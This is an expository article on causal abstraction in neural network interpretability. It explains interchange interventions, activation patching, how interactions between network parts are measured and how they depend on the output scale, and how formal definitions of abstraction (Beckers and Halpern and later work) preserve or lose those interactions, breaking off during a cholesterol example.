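# When high-level causal abstractions of neural networks lose the interactions between parts

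## Networks as causal models, and what an interaction is

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. Anyone with a copy of a network can print every weight and intermediate value, but a person can understand almost nothing from billions of numbers, so researchers look for a shorter description that is still true of the network. A causal abstraction describes the network with a small causal model, perhaps an algorithm of three or four steps or a diagram of a few connected parts. Researchers test it by changing things inside both the small model and the network and checking that they respond alike. The Stanford AI Lab's introduction to the method says people want to know whether a network treats all groups fairly or is safe to deploy, and that these questions need answers in high-level terms that stay faithful to the details.

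Parts of a network often depend on one another. One part may matter only while another is active, or may take over when another fails. A summary can describe each part correctly on its own and still get these dependencies wrong. If someone relies on that summary when switching off a part, the rest of the network may behave in ways they didn't expect.

### A network as a causal model

Causal models go back to the work of the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Models*). *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) applies a version of them to neural networks. In this version, a causal model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values, and one equation per variable that gives its value from the values of the others.

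One of their examples has two variables. X is a digit from 0 to 9 whose equation sets it to 0, and Y is true when X is greater than 5. Without intervention, X is 0 and Y is false. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a constant and recomputes everything downstream. Forcing X to 7 makes Y true. Forcing Y to true leaves X at 0, because the equation for X does not mention Y. This asymmetry is the reason for calling the model causal, and a table of which values tend to occur together would not contain it.

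A trained network fits this definition. Its variables are its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, and the equation for each activation is the arithmetic the network uses to compute it. Supplying an input is an intervention on the input variables. Plečko (2024), in *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis*, takes the general definition of a structural causal model from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. That definition also includes background variables with a probability distribution, to cover influences from outside the model. Geiger and colleagues leave probability out because a fixed network gives the same activations every time it runs on the same input. They also note that a researcher can measure and set every small variable in a network exactly, which is an advantage over studying weather, brains or economies. It is still hard to decide which interventions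 to make and in what terms to describe the results.

### Proposing a smaller model as a summary

The low-level model is the network with all its activations, and the high-level model is the proposed summary of it. To compare them, a researcher needs an abstraction map, τ, which takes a complete state of the low-level model and returns a state of the high-level model.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task they call hierarchical equality. The input is four shapes in two pairs, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm has variables Y₁ and Y₂ for whether the first and second pairs match, and an output Z for whether Y₁ and Y₂ are equal. They chose the weights of a small network by hand so that it would carry out this algorithm. The map τ turns the first four neurons of the first hidden layer into a value for Y₁, the other four into a value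 for Y₂, and the larger of the two output neurons into a value for Z. The remaining hidden neurons are marginalised variables, meaning that the network requires them but they correspond to nothing in the algorithm.

The basic test compares two ways of computing an intervention's effect. In the first, the researcher intervenes on the network, lets it recompute, and applies τ to the result. In the second, the researcher translates the same intervention into the high-level model's terms, intervenes on that model, and lets it recompute. If both give the same high-level state, the high-level model is correct about that intervention. An exact abstraction must pass this test for every intervention that has a translation, though formal definitions differ over which interventions those are.

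Useful summaries leave out detail. Geiger and colleagues give the example of assembly code, which describes a computation precisely even though it omits what happens to individual bits in the hardware. Leaving out a detail is an error when that detail would have changed the outcome of some intervention.

### An interchange intervention, step by step

A hidden location in a real network may hold hundreds of numbers. A researcher who makes up values for them will probably choose a combination that no input produces and to which τ assigns no high-level value. The usual solution is an interchange intervention, which sets the location to the values it takes when the network runs on another input.

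In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain causal abstraction with a network that adds three digits x, y and z. They hypothesize that the network computes S₁ = x + y at an internal location L₁, carries z separately at a location L₂ (the small model calls this copy w), and then adds the two.

1. Run the network on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and save the activations at L₁.
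2. Run it again on a base input, (1, 2, 3), but overwrite the activations at L₁ with the saved ones.
3. Let everything after L₁ recompute, and note the output.
4. Make the matching change in the small model. S₁ becomes 4 + 5 = 9 while z stays at 3, so the predicted output is 12.

An output of 12 supports the hypothesis. The output would be 6 if L₁ played no part in the sum, 15 if L₁ already held the total of all three digits, and 9 if it held only x or only y, so this pair of inputs doesn't distinguish the last two cases. Some pairs rule out very little. With (2, 1, 6) as the source, S₁ is 3 in both runs and the predicted output is 6, so a location that has no effect on the output would also pass the test.

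One pair is therefore weak evidence, so researchers test many. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of interchange interventions on which the network's output matches the high-level model's prediction. If the source is always the same input as the base, nothing changes inside the network and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. With different sources, IIA is a stricter measure. A network can answer every question correctly and still have imperfect IIA, which means that it computes the answers in some way other than the one proposed.

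An IIA score is hard to interpret by itself because the chance level varies. With digits from 0 to 9, the adder has a million base–source pairs, and x + y is the same in base and source for 6.7% of them, so an idle location scores 0.067. In the hierarchical equality task, with the three shapes equally common, the first pair matches in both base and source or in neither 5 times in 9, so an idle location scores 0.56.

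Suppose the adder passes on every pair for L₁, and passes again when the researcher tests L₂ as the location of w. Each of those tests changes only one internal variable, so setting S₁ from one source and w from another is a separate test.

The same operation works on language models, where it is more often called activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes running a model on "The Louvre is in", saving some activations, and writing them into a run on "The Colosseum is in". The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so a shift from "Rome" towards "Paris" suggests that the saved activations carry information about the landmark. The patched output usually lies between the two ordinary outputs, so most patching studies measure how far a numerical score moves instead of counting matches.

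### What an interaction is

Take two parts of a network, A and B, and two states for each. The state a₀ might be A's activation on the base input and a₁ its activation on a source input, with b₀ and b₁ the same for B. Let Y be a number that describes the output. The interaction between A and B is

$$Y(a_1,b_1) - Y(a_1,b_0) - Y(a_0,b_1) + Y(a_0,b_0).$$

This is the effect of changing both parts minus the sum of the effects of changing each alone. The terms can also be grouped as the effect of changing A while B is at b₁, minus the effect of changing A while B is at b₀, which is closer to how Plečko introduces the idea. The formula needs four runs. Patching A alone and then B alone from the same starting point gives three of them, counting the unpatched run. The fourth, with both changes made together, has to be run separately.

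A value of zero means the two effects add. A positive value means the joint change leaves Y higher than adding the separate effects would, and a negative value means it leaves Y lower. The first two rows of the table use the adder's numbers (S₁ goes from 3 to 9 and w from 3 to 6), and the other rows count "true" as 1 and "false" as 0.

| How the output combines A and B | Neither changed | A changed | B changed | Both changed | Interaction |
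|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 6 | 12 | 9 | 15 | 0 |
| Product | 9 | 27 | 18 | 54 | +18 |
| A AND B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| A OR B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| A equals B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +2 |

The AND and OR rows come up often in work on language models. In an AND arrangement, a researcher who starts with both parts off and switches them on one at a time finds no effect, because neither does anything alone. In an OR arrangement with both parts on, switching off either one changes nothing, because the other is enough. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup components, whose contribution appears or grows when another component is disabled, as an OR arrangement. In their experience the backup is usually partial, so the original component still shows some effect but looks weaker than it is.

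In the equality row, changing A lowers the output if B is in one state and raises it if B is in the other. Epidemiologists know this pattern well. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori*. In that study, alcohol appeared to promote infection in younger people and prevent it in older ones, so a single average effect would describe neither group.

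The sign of an interaction depends on how each part's states are labeled. Swapping a₀ and a₁ reverses the sign, but swapping the two labels within both parts leaves it unchanged. A report of a "negative interaction" therefore means little unless the reader knows which states are the starting point.

### The output scale matters

Interaction also depends on how one measures the output. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) a raw score called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. If there are only two candidate tokens and one has a logit fixed at 0, the other has a probability of 0.50 when its logit is 0, 0.88 when its logit is 2, and 0.98 when its logit is 4.

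Suppose that A and B each add 2 to a logit that starts at 0. The four logits are 0, 2, 2 and 4, and the interaction is zero. The four probabilities are 0.50, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98, and the interaction is about −0.28. The network is the same in both calculations. The second change has less effect on the probability because the first has already brought it close to 1.

The interaction in probability also depends on the starting logit. If the logit begins at −4, the probability is 0.02 with neither part, 0.12 with either one alone and 0.50 with both, so the interaction is +0.28. If it begins at −2, the interaction is zero. Heimersheim and Nanda make a similar point about single parts, noting that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the baseline.

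All-or-nothing measures make the distortion worse. Suppose two parts each add 2 to the correct token's logit, which starts at −3. The model answers wrongly with neither part (−3) or only one (−1), and correctly with both (+1). If we score only whether the answer is correct, these purely additive parts look like an AND gate. If the logit starts at −1 instead, they look like an OR gate. IIA is usually an all-or-nothing measure, because it counts only whether the final answer matches. It can therefore register an interaction that exists only at the decision threshold, or miss a large one that never moves the output across that threshold.

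The choice of scale also changes published conclusions. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) patched feed-forward layers in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI language model from 2019, to find where it recalls facts. The last token of the subject's name stood out clearly when they measured effects in probability, but much less when they used the difference between two logits.

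The problem is old outside AI. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) weighs the arguments for measuring interaction between risks on an additive scale, where effects are differences, or a multiplicative one, where they are ratios. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that if two factors both cause an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on at least one of these scales. For example, if the risk is 10% with neither factor, 20% with either one alone and 30% with both, the effects add exactly, but the first factor doubles the risk when the second is absent and raises it by only half when the second is present. However, no rescaling that preserves the order of the outputs can remove a reversal in the direction of an effect, as in the equality row.

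Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences for language models, arguing that components contribute to logits roughly additively. That is a good reason to use them when describing the mechanism, while someone who cares how often a model produces a harmful sentence has reason to use probabilities. Either choice is defensible, but a claim that two parts do not interact is incomplete without the scale on which the interaction was measured.

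### Why transformers make interactions likely

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token position, called the residual stream, and passes it through a series of layers, where two kinds of component add to its values. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original token's numbers and everything earlier components have added.

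Attention heads move information between token positions. A head computes a query at one position and a key at each position it can draw on, and the match between query and key decides how much information it copies from where. Feed-forward layers, also called MLPs, work on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the standard form as

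$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2,$$

where h is the residual stream at that position, the W's and b's are learned weights, and σ is a nonlinear function. The simplest common choice for σ, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. A set of these components that together carry out some behaviour, along with the connections between them, is a circuit.

Addition alone produces no interactions; they arise because later components apply nonlinear functions to the shared sum. Suppose a ReLU neuron's input starts at −3, and components A and B each add 2. With neither change, A alone, B alone and both, the input is −3, −1, −1 and +1, and the output is 0, 0, 0 and 1. The interaction is +1, even though A and B never communicate. If the input had started at +5, the outputs would be 5, 7, 7 and 9, and the interaction would be zero because all four inputs are on the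 linear part of the function. If the input starts at 0, A adds 2 and B subtracts 2, the outputs are 0, 2, 0 and 0, and the interaction is −2 because B blocks A's effect.

Attention also creates interactions, because the match between a query and a key is a product. A component that alters the query and one that alters the key therefore interact much like the product row in the table. Layer normalisation is another source, since it rescales the stream before each layer according to the size of its contents. Barez and colleagues follow common practice and treat the scaling factor as fixed for a given input. But interventions change the stream and can change that factor, so each component has some influence on how much the others are scaled.

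Vaidyanathan and colleagues give an upper limit on the size of these effects. They compare a component, and everything that flows around it, on two inputs. For smooth downstream functions, the interaction is at most the size of the change in the component, times the size of the change in the surrounding flow, times the greatest curvature of the downstream function over the region these changes span. The interaction is zero if either change is zero, or if the downstream function is a weighted sum plus a constant over that region. Two prompts that differ by one word will therefore tend to give small interactions, and a researcher who tests only such prompts may conclude that the parts are more independent than they are.

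Whether a network's parts interact depends partly on how the network was made. Elhage and colleagues note that heads can avoid interacting by writing to separate parts of the residual stream. Tracr, a tool that compiles short programs directly into transformer weights, gives each program variable its own part of the stream. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 compiled programs and found that in 99 of them, the interaction between each component and its surroundings stayed below 0.00001 on every input pair. They warn that such models, which researchers use to benchmark circuit-finding methods, probably do not reflect conditions in real transformers. A method can look reliable on compiled networks partly because they contain so little interaction for it to miss.

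A high-level model can represent an interaction between two parts in one of its equations, as the equality algorithm does in the equation for Z. It can also combine both parts into a single variable. The interaction then no longer appears in the equations, but this does no harm as long as the abstraction map still gives that variable the right value. If the model leaves out one of the parts, however, or records two separate effects where the network has a joint one, its predictions will be wrong for some change that involves both parts.

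## Exact abstraction: what Beckers and Halpern's definitions keep

Measuring an interaction between two parts takes four runs, including one in which both parts change. A definition of abstraction therefore preserves interactions only if it requires the high-level model to be correct under joint interventions. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) compares five definitions, each stricter than the one before, and uses small examples to show what goes wrong without each added condition. The examples concern voters, pixels and the energy of an object, but they also apply to neural networks, and the theory of Geiger and colleagues builds on this work.

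### Exact and uniform transformations

Beckers and Halpern start from exact transformation, a definition that Rubenstein and colleagues published in 2017. It applies to causal models with a probability distribution over contexts, where a context is one setting of the background variables. (For a network, the input can play this role.) Besides the abstraction map τ, the definition uses a second map, ω, which translates each allowed low-level intervention into a high-level one. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level one if, for every allowed low-level intervention i,

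$$\Pr\nolimits_H^{\,\omega(i)} = \tau\big(\Pr\nolimits_L^{\,i}\big).$$

The left side is the distribution of high-level states after the translated intervention. The right side is the distribution of low-level states after i, with τ applied to each state. ω must also meet two conditions. Every allowed high-level intervention must be the translation of some low-level intervention, and if one low-level intervention extends another by setting more variables, its translation must equal or extend the other's translation.

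In the paper's running example, 99 people vote on a proposal after a campaign that can run one, both or neither of two advertisements. The low-level model records every vote and the total. The high-level model records the number of yes votes in each of three groups of 33, and whether the proposal won. Within a group, the advertisements affect everyone's probability of voting yes in the same way. If the researcher intervenes only on the advertisements, the high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level model.

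Many models that summarise nothing also count as exact transformations. Suppose two unrelated models each have a single context with probability 1 and allow only the empty intervention, which changes nothing. Each model then has one state that it always reaches. If τ sends every state of the first model to the state that the second one reaches, the second is an exact transformation of the first, and a similar map in the other direction makes the first an exact transformation of the second. An interpretability researcher who compares a network with its summary on one input, without intervening, could likewise accept an unrelated model as a summary.

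A uniform transformation must work for every distribution over low-level contexts: for each one, some distribution over high-level contexts has to make the equation true. Beckers and Halpern prove that this is equivalent to a condition without any probabilities. There must be a map τ_U from low-level contexts to high-level contexts such that, for every low-level context u and allowed intervention i,

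$$\tau\big(M_L(u,i)\big) = M_H\big(\tau_U(u),\,\omega(i)\big),$$

where M(u, i) is the state that a model reaches in context u after intervention i. This is the commuting equation, which puts the basic test of an abstraction into symbols.

Even a uniform transformation can relate a model with a causal link to one without it. In Example 3.10, two models each have binary variables X₁ and X₂. In the first model, X₂ copies X₁. In the second, each variable follows its own background variable and neither affects the other. The only interventions allowed are setting X₁ in the first model and setting both variables to the same value in the second. Setting X₁ to 1 in the first model produces (1, 1), as does setting both variables to 1 in the second. If τ leaves states as they are and ω pairs up these interventions, each model is a uniform transformation of the other.

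Of the four joint settings of X₁ and X₂, only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur here. If a third variable depended on both, the comparison would give the same result whether that variable computed X₁ AND X₂ or X₁ OR X₂, even though these have interactions of opposite sign.

### Letting τ fix the translation

Beckers and Halpern trace the problem to the free choice of ω. If τ leaves every state alone, "set X₁" ought to translate into "set X₁", and the example works only because ω turns it into "set both". In a τ-abstraction the researcher no longer chooses the translation, because τ determines it:

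$$\omega_\tau(X \leftarrow x) = (Y \leftarrow y) \quad\text{when}\quad \tau(\mathrm{Rst}(x)) = \mathrm{Rst}(y).$$

Rst(x) is the set of all low-level states in which the variables X have the values x, whatever values the other variables have. The low-level intervention that sets X to x is translated by applying τ to every state in this set. If the resulting set consists of all high-level states in which some variables Y have the values y, the translation sets Y to y. Otherwise, the intervention has no translation.

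In the voting example, making exactly 20 of the 33 people in the first group vote yes translates into setting that group's count to 20. Making the third voter vote yes has no translation, because it neither fixes the count nor leaves it unrestricted. The count can still be anything from 1 to 33, but it can't be 0.

A τ-abstraction also requires every high-level state to be the image of some low-level state, and likewise for contexts. This rules out high-level models with invented parts. Example 3.11 adds a switch X\* to the high-level model that affects every other variable. When X\* is 1, the other variables behave as in the low-level model, and when X\* is 0, their equations can be anything. A uniform transformation allows this because τ maps every low-level state to a high-level state where X\* is 1, even though X\*'s interactions with the other variables may correspond to nothing in the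 low-level model.

### Strong abstraction and the problem of shared parts

Under a τ-abstraction, the researcher still chooses which low-level interventions to consider. Strong τ-abstraction removes that choice by imposing two conditions. Every high-level intervention, including every joint one, must be the translation of some low-level intervention, and the commuting equation must hold for every low-level intervention that has a translation.

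Three of the paper's examples fail this test, and in each of them a low-level part contributes to two high-level variables.

Example 3.16 describes an object by its speed v, height h and mass m, and summarises these as kinetic energy K = ½mv² and potential energy P = 9.81mh. Neither energy affects the other in the high-level model. Suppose all three low-level values are 1, so K is 0.5 and P is 9.81. Changing the mass to 2 doubles both energies. But a mass of 2 is compatible with any pair of energies, given a suitable speed and height, so "set the mass to 2" translates to "do nothing", and the high-level model predicts no change.

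The same problem arises when low-level variables are set jointly. Setting mass and speed together translates into setting K alone, yet the new mass also changes P. (Beckers and Halpern say the example fails both conditions for strong abstraction. By their own rule it meets the first, because joint settings like this one translate into every intervention on a single energy.) Setting the speed alone, the obvious way to change K without changing P, has no translation unless the speed is zero, because at any other speed the object cannot have potential energy without also having kinetic energy.

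They fix this by allowing only two kinds of intervention: doing nothing, and setting all three low-level variables at once. The energies then form a τ-abstraction of the object. A researcher can still produce all four combinations of two kinetic and two potential energies, and so can measure how K and P interact in their effect on something else. But the summary can no longer represent a change in mass that leaves speed and height the same.

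In Example 3.17, the low-level model is a 100 × 100 grid of black and white pixels, and the summary has two counts: the black pixels in the upper half and those in the left half. The halves share a quadrant of 2,500 pixels, so the counts cannot differ by more than 2,500. Suppose we want to know whether the two counts interact in their effect on what a viewer perceives when each goes from 1,000 to 4,000. The formula requires the settings (4,000, 1,000) and (1,000, 4,000), but no image has either, so the interaction is undefined. If each count goes from 1,000 to 3,000 instead, images exist for all four combinations of counts, and the interaction is defined.

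The summary is not a strong abstraction, because fixing one count restricts the other, so neither can be set alone. If every pair of counts is treated as a high-level state, the summary isn't a τ-abstraction either, since no image maps to the impossible pairs. Beckers and Halpern avoid this problem by allowing only the possible pairs as high-level states. They also point out that a single count of the black pixels in the two halves taken together would be a strong abstraction. That count doesn't represent the halves separately, so it can't represent an interaction between them.

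Example 3.18 is the closest to a neural network. Three independent binary parts, X₁, X₂ and X₃, determine two high-level variables:

$$Y_1 = X_1 \lor X_3, \qquad Y_2 = X_2 \lor X_3,$$

where ∨ means OR. The high-level model treats Y₁ and Y₂ as unrelated. Every high-level intervention has a match here. For example, switching X₁ on sets Y₁ to 1, switching X₁ and X₃ off sets Y₁ to 0, and setting all three parts can produce any of the four joint states.

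The summary nevertheless fails on X₃. Once X₃ is off, Y₁ equals X₁ and Y₂ equals X₂, so all four high-level states remain possible and "switch X₃ off" translates into "do nothing". But if X₃ was the only part switched on, switching it off changes (Y₁, Y₂) from (1, 1) to (0, 0), where a researcher who trusted the summary would expect no effect.

Here too, restricting the interventions to those that switch X₃ off recovers a τ-abstraction. Y₁ and Y₂ are then independent, but only because the researcher has disabled the part they both depend on. Someone who disables a shared component in a network before studying the rest may likewise get an account that is correct for the altered network but wrong for the intact one.

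### Constructive abstraction and the interactions it preserves

The strictest definition, constructive abstraction, rules out shared parts directly. It requires a strong abstraction in which the low-level variables divide into non-overlapping groups, one for each high-level variable, plus a possibly empty group of leftovers. The map τ then splits into maps τ₁, …, τₙ, each of which depends only on its own group. So mass cannot belong to the groups for both K and P, and X₃ cannot belong to the groups for both Y₁ and Y₂. Beckers and Halpern expect this definition to be the most useful in practice.

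Strong abstraction is already enough to make interactions between high-level variables exact. Take two high-level variables A and B, two values for each, and a high-level output Y. Setting A to aⱼ and B to bₖ is a high-level intervention, so by the first condition some low-level intervention iⱼₖ translates into it. By the commuting equation,

$$Y_H(a_j,b_k) = \tau_Y\big(M_L(u,i_{jk})\big),$$

where τ_Y is the part of τ that gives the value of Y. This holds for all four combinations, with the low-level context u the same throughout. The four terms of the interaction formula therefore match one by one, and so does the interaction. The same argument covers three-way and higher interactions, because they need only more joint settings of the same kind.

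The equality applies to the output after τ maps it, and τ may change the scale. Suppose the third group of voters casts 10 yes votes, and the yes votes in the first and second groups each go from 10 to 25. The proposal needs 50 yes votes to pass.

| Output | Neither group changed | First changed | Second changed | Both changed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total votes (low level) | 30 | 45 | 45 | 60 | 0 |
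| Proposal wins (high level) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

The high-level model correctly shows that the groups interact in determining whether the proposal wins. It leaves out the total, on which their effects are additive.

Grouping can also hide interactions by letting them cancel. Suppose four people in a group vote yes only after seeing both advertisements, and the other four vote yes after seeing at least one. The group's count of yes votes is 0 with no advertisement, 4 with either one alone and 8 with both, so the advertisements do not interact in their effect on the count. The count is still an exact summary, even though the advertisements interact in their effect on each of the eight people.

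An interaction between two members of the same group becomes part of τ. For example, kinetic energy K combines mass and speed. If both start at 1, doubling the mass raises K from 0.5 to 1, doubling the speed raises it to 2, and doubling both raises it to 4. The interaction is 4 − 1 − 2 + 0.5 = 1.5, but no equation in the high-level model contains both mass and speed, because the formula ½mv² is part of τ. Nothing is lost as long as everything downstream depends only on K. If the members of a group also have different effects elsewhere, one value for the group cannot predict them all (see the section on total cholesterol).

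### What a left-out part is allowed to do

A summary of a language model usually leaves out most of the network. Under the definition, the omitted parts are marginalised variables in the leftover group. The full set of interventions places a very strong condition on these variables.

Suppose Z is a leftover variable and a researcher sets it to some value z. Because τ ignores Z and every other low-level variable remains free, all high-level states are still possible. The translation of "set Z to z" is therefore "do nothing". The commuting equation has to hold both for this intervention and for the empty one, so

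$$\tau\big(M_L(u, Z \leftarrow z)\big) = M_H(\tau_U(u)) = \tau\big(M_L(u)\big).$$

Setting Z must leave every high-level variable unchanged, in every context. This also holds when the researcher sets some of the groups, because "set A's group and Z" translates into "set A", just as "set A's group" does. So Z can have no effect of its own and can't interact with anything in the summary.

Few useful summaries meet this condition. Under the strict definition, a summary cannot omit even a step that just passes a signal along. In a chain X → Z → Y, let Z copy X and let Y copy Z. The obvious summary leaves out Z and has Y copy X. It is right about every intervention on X and Y. But if X is 0 and someone sets Z to 1, Y becomes 1. Setting Z translates to no intervention in the summary, so the summary predicts that Y stays at 0.

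The strict reading also affects interventions on single members of a group. If a high-level variable is A AND B, switching A on still leaves that variable free to be 0 or 1, so the intervention also translates into "do nothing". But if A was off and B was on, switching A on changes the high-level variable from 0 to 1. In another of the paper's examples, the high-level model records only the average of several real-valued variables. Setting one of them to 5 shifts the average but leaves every average possible. Beckers and Halpern write that only interventions on whole groups have translations in this example, and they count it as a constructive abstraction, but their rule as stated also translates this intervention on a single member. A summary that folds an interaction into one variable will often fail for this reason, unless the researcher agrees to intervene only on whole groups.

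Later definitions do adopt that convention. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) uses a version of constructive abstraction in which a test sets all the low-level variables behind some collection of high-level ones and never sets a leftover variable. Similarly, in the framework of *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2024), the researcher first marks some low-level variables as relevant, and the consistency test intervenes only on those. Under either convention the chain passes. Lorenz and Tull also define a weaker relation, interchange abstraction, for cases where a researcher cannot try every value. It tests only the values that a group takes when the low-level model runs on some input, which are the values an interchange intervention supplies.

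These conventions make abstraction practical, but they give up the guarantee about variables left out of the high-level model. Suppose Y is on only when X and Z are both on, and Z is on for every input. The high-level model "Y copies X" passes every test that doesn't intervene on Z, even though X and Z have an interaction of +1. If someone later turns Z off, X will no longer affect Y.

Lorenz and Tull give a related example in which a low-level variable with a constant value determines both X and Y. A summary can omit this common cause and list X and Y as two unconnected constants, and it still counts as a constructive abstraction under their definition. If we add an output that needs at least one of X and Y, the summary correctly predicts that the output remains if either one is switched off. But it does not show that switching off the common cause removes both.

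*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) has a rule that would exclude this case. A summary may delete a variable by connecting its causes directly to its effects, unless the variable has arrows to two different variables. Z can therefore be deleted from the chain X → Z → Y, but a common cause has to stay. The restriction seems sensible for anyone who cares about interactions, though in a transformer it would keep nearly every variable, because most components write to a stream that many later components read.

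### Three operations that build a summary

Geiger and colleagues break the move from a low-level to a high-level model into three operations, which makes it easier to see where the high-level model goes wrong. Marginalisation removes the variables left out of the high-level model and links their causes directly to their effects. Variable merge turns each group of remaining variables into a single variable. Value merge then treats some of that variable's values as the same. They prove that any division into groups, together with its maps, amounts to these three operations in this order.

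The operations differ in how much they risk losing interactions. Variable merge by itself loses nothing about the system, because the merged variable keeps every combination of its members' values. Merging two binary parts gives a variable with four values, and AND, OR and equality remain distinct functions of it. Marginalisation hides whatever depends on the state of a removed part. Geiger and colleagues relate it to the idea in philosophy of science that a cause can be insensitive to background conditions, and say that their definition essentially guarantees perfect insensitivity. This follows from the argument above if the full set of interventions is used, but a test that never varies the background cannot establish insensitivity.

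Value merge is safe when the merged values have the same effects. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. A model of when the bird pecks can safely treat crimson and scarlet as one value, because the bird pecks at both.

Their Example 4 shows a harmful merge. X can be 0 or 1, with 0 as its default, and Y equals X + 2. The high-level model keeps Y but merges both values of X into the single value "True", so it cannot express how Y depends on X. The construction produces the equation Y = Y, which holds for both Y = 2 and Y = 3. The high-level model therefore has two solutions where the original has one, so it is not a constructive abstraction.

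A longer example in the same paper concerns a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, and it fails in a more instructive way. The network computes

$$Y_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad Y_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\quad Y_3=x_1+x_2,$$

and outputs Z = ½(Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃), which always equals the larger input. To summarise it, Geiger and colleagues remove Y₃, merge Y₁ and Y₂, and then reduce the merged variable to one bit, Y\*, for whether x₁ is at least x₂. In the high-level model, the output is x₁ if Y\* is 1 and x₂ if Y\* is 0. They describe the result as a constructive abstraction.

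The high-level model matches the network on ordinary inputs but not under an interchange intervention. If we run the network on (3, 1) but set Y₁ and Y₂ to the values they take on (1, 3), they change from (2, 0) to (0, 2). Y₃ stays at 4, so the output stays at ½(0 + 2 + 4) = 3. In the high-level model, the same change switches Y\* from 1 to 0, and the output falls from 3 to 1.

Suppose the inputs and the patched pair each come from either (3, 1) or (1, 3). The network's output is 3 in all four combinations, because it only adds Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃, so the interaction is zero. The high-level output is 3 when the inputs and the pair come from the same source and 1 when they don't, so the interaction is +4. The high-level model therefore has a selector that the network does not contain. The value merge causes this, since the model still gives 3 in every case before that step. Removing Y₃ causes a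 separate error. Setting Y₃ to 0 on the input (3, 1) lowers the network's output to 1, and the high-level model cannot represent that change.

### Does exactness require separate groups?

Beckers and Halpern conjecture that every strong abstraction is also constructive, perhaps subject to a few minor technical conditions. The examples make this plausible, because when two high-level variables share a low-level part, changing that part tends to break the commuting equation, or one of the variables cannot be set alone. If the conjecture is right, a summary that is exact for every intervention that has a translation must, subject to those conditions, divide the network into separate groups.

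Many researchers instead expect a concept to correspond to a direction in the space of activations, spread over many neurons, with each neuron contributing to many concepts. Using category theory, a branch of mathematics about how processes compose, Englberger and Dhami offer two examples of this kind as strong abstractions that are not constructive. In the first, two neurons represent two concepts whose directions are at right angles to each other but tilted relative to the neurons' axes. In the second, two neurons represent three concepts.

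Neither example seems to refute the conjecture as Beckers and Halpern stated it. In a simple version of the first, neurons a and b encode the concepts P = a + b and Q = a − b. Setting a to 1 makes P and Q add up to 2 but fixes neither, so this intervention has no high-level translation. Setting both neurons fixes both concepts. No setting of neurons to constants fixes P and leaves Q free, so the high-level intervention that sets only P has no match, and the abstraction is not strong. With three concepts in two neurons, any two of the concepts determine the third, as with the pixel counts, so most combinations of values cannot occur.

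The examples do count as exact abstractions under a broader notion of intervention. Changing P while preserving Q is easy if the new values of a and b may depend on the old ones. Geiger and colleagues define such operations, which they call interventionals, so that their theory can cover concepts spread over several neurons. Lorenz and Tull observe that the intuition behind the conjecture assumes interventions can only set low-level variables to constants. They say that in their own framework, imposing that restriction is equivalent to finding a division into separate groups. They do not regard this as a proof, because their framework differs from Beckers and Halpern's in other ways, and as of February 2026 they described the conjecture as open.

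In the tilted case, a researcher can still measure the interaction between P and Q, because setting both neurons each time can produce all four combinations of two values of P and two of Q. A correct summary will reproduce that interaction. Three concepts in two neurons are a harder problem, because some of the settings needed to measure an interaction may not exist. Allowing τ to read arbitrary combinations of neurons also creates the risk, discussed in a later section, that a sufficiently flexible map does the computing itself.

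## Total cholesterol: merging parts that act differently

Constructive abstraction requires each high-level variable to have its own group of low-level variables, but τ may still discard a difference within a group that matters later. The standard example is cholesterol. *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) notes that doctors normally report a patient's total cholesterol, although it includes several kinds. The example uses two of them, low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL).

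*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), in which Rubenstein and colleagues defined exact transformations, describes experiments on total cholesterol, which researchers once thought was an important factor in heart disease. They put patients on diets that raised or lowered it, and a higher total led to more heart disease in some experiments and less in others. The paper explains that LDL raises the risk and HDL lowers it, so diets that raise the total equally can have opposite effects.

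### One total, two effects

The numbers in this table are invented for illustration. LDL is either 120 or 160, HDL is either 40 or 80, and total cholesterol is their sum. The last two columns give a person's risk of heart disease in two imaginary worlds.

| LDL | HDL | Total | Risk without interaction | Risk with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 40 | 160 | 10% | 10% |
| 160 | 40 | 200 | 16% | 16% |
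| 120 | 80 | 200 | 6% | 6% |
| 160 | 80 | 240 | 12% | 8% |

In the world without interaction, the higher LDL level always adds 6 percentage points to the risk and the higher HDL level always subtracts 4. Even so, setting total cholesterol to 200 has no single effect. For someone who starts with an LDL of 120 and an HDL of 40, it raises the risk to 16% if LDL goes up and lowers it to 6% if HDL goes up.

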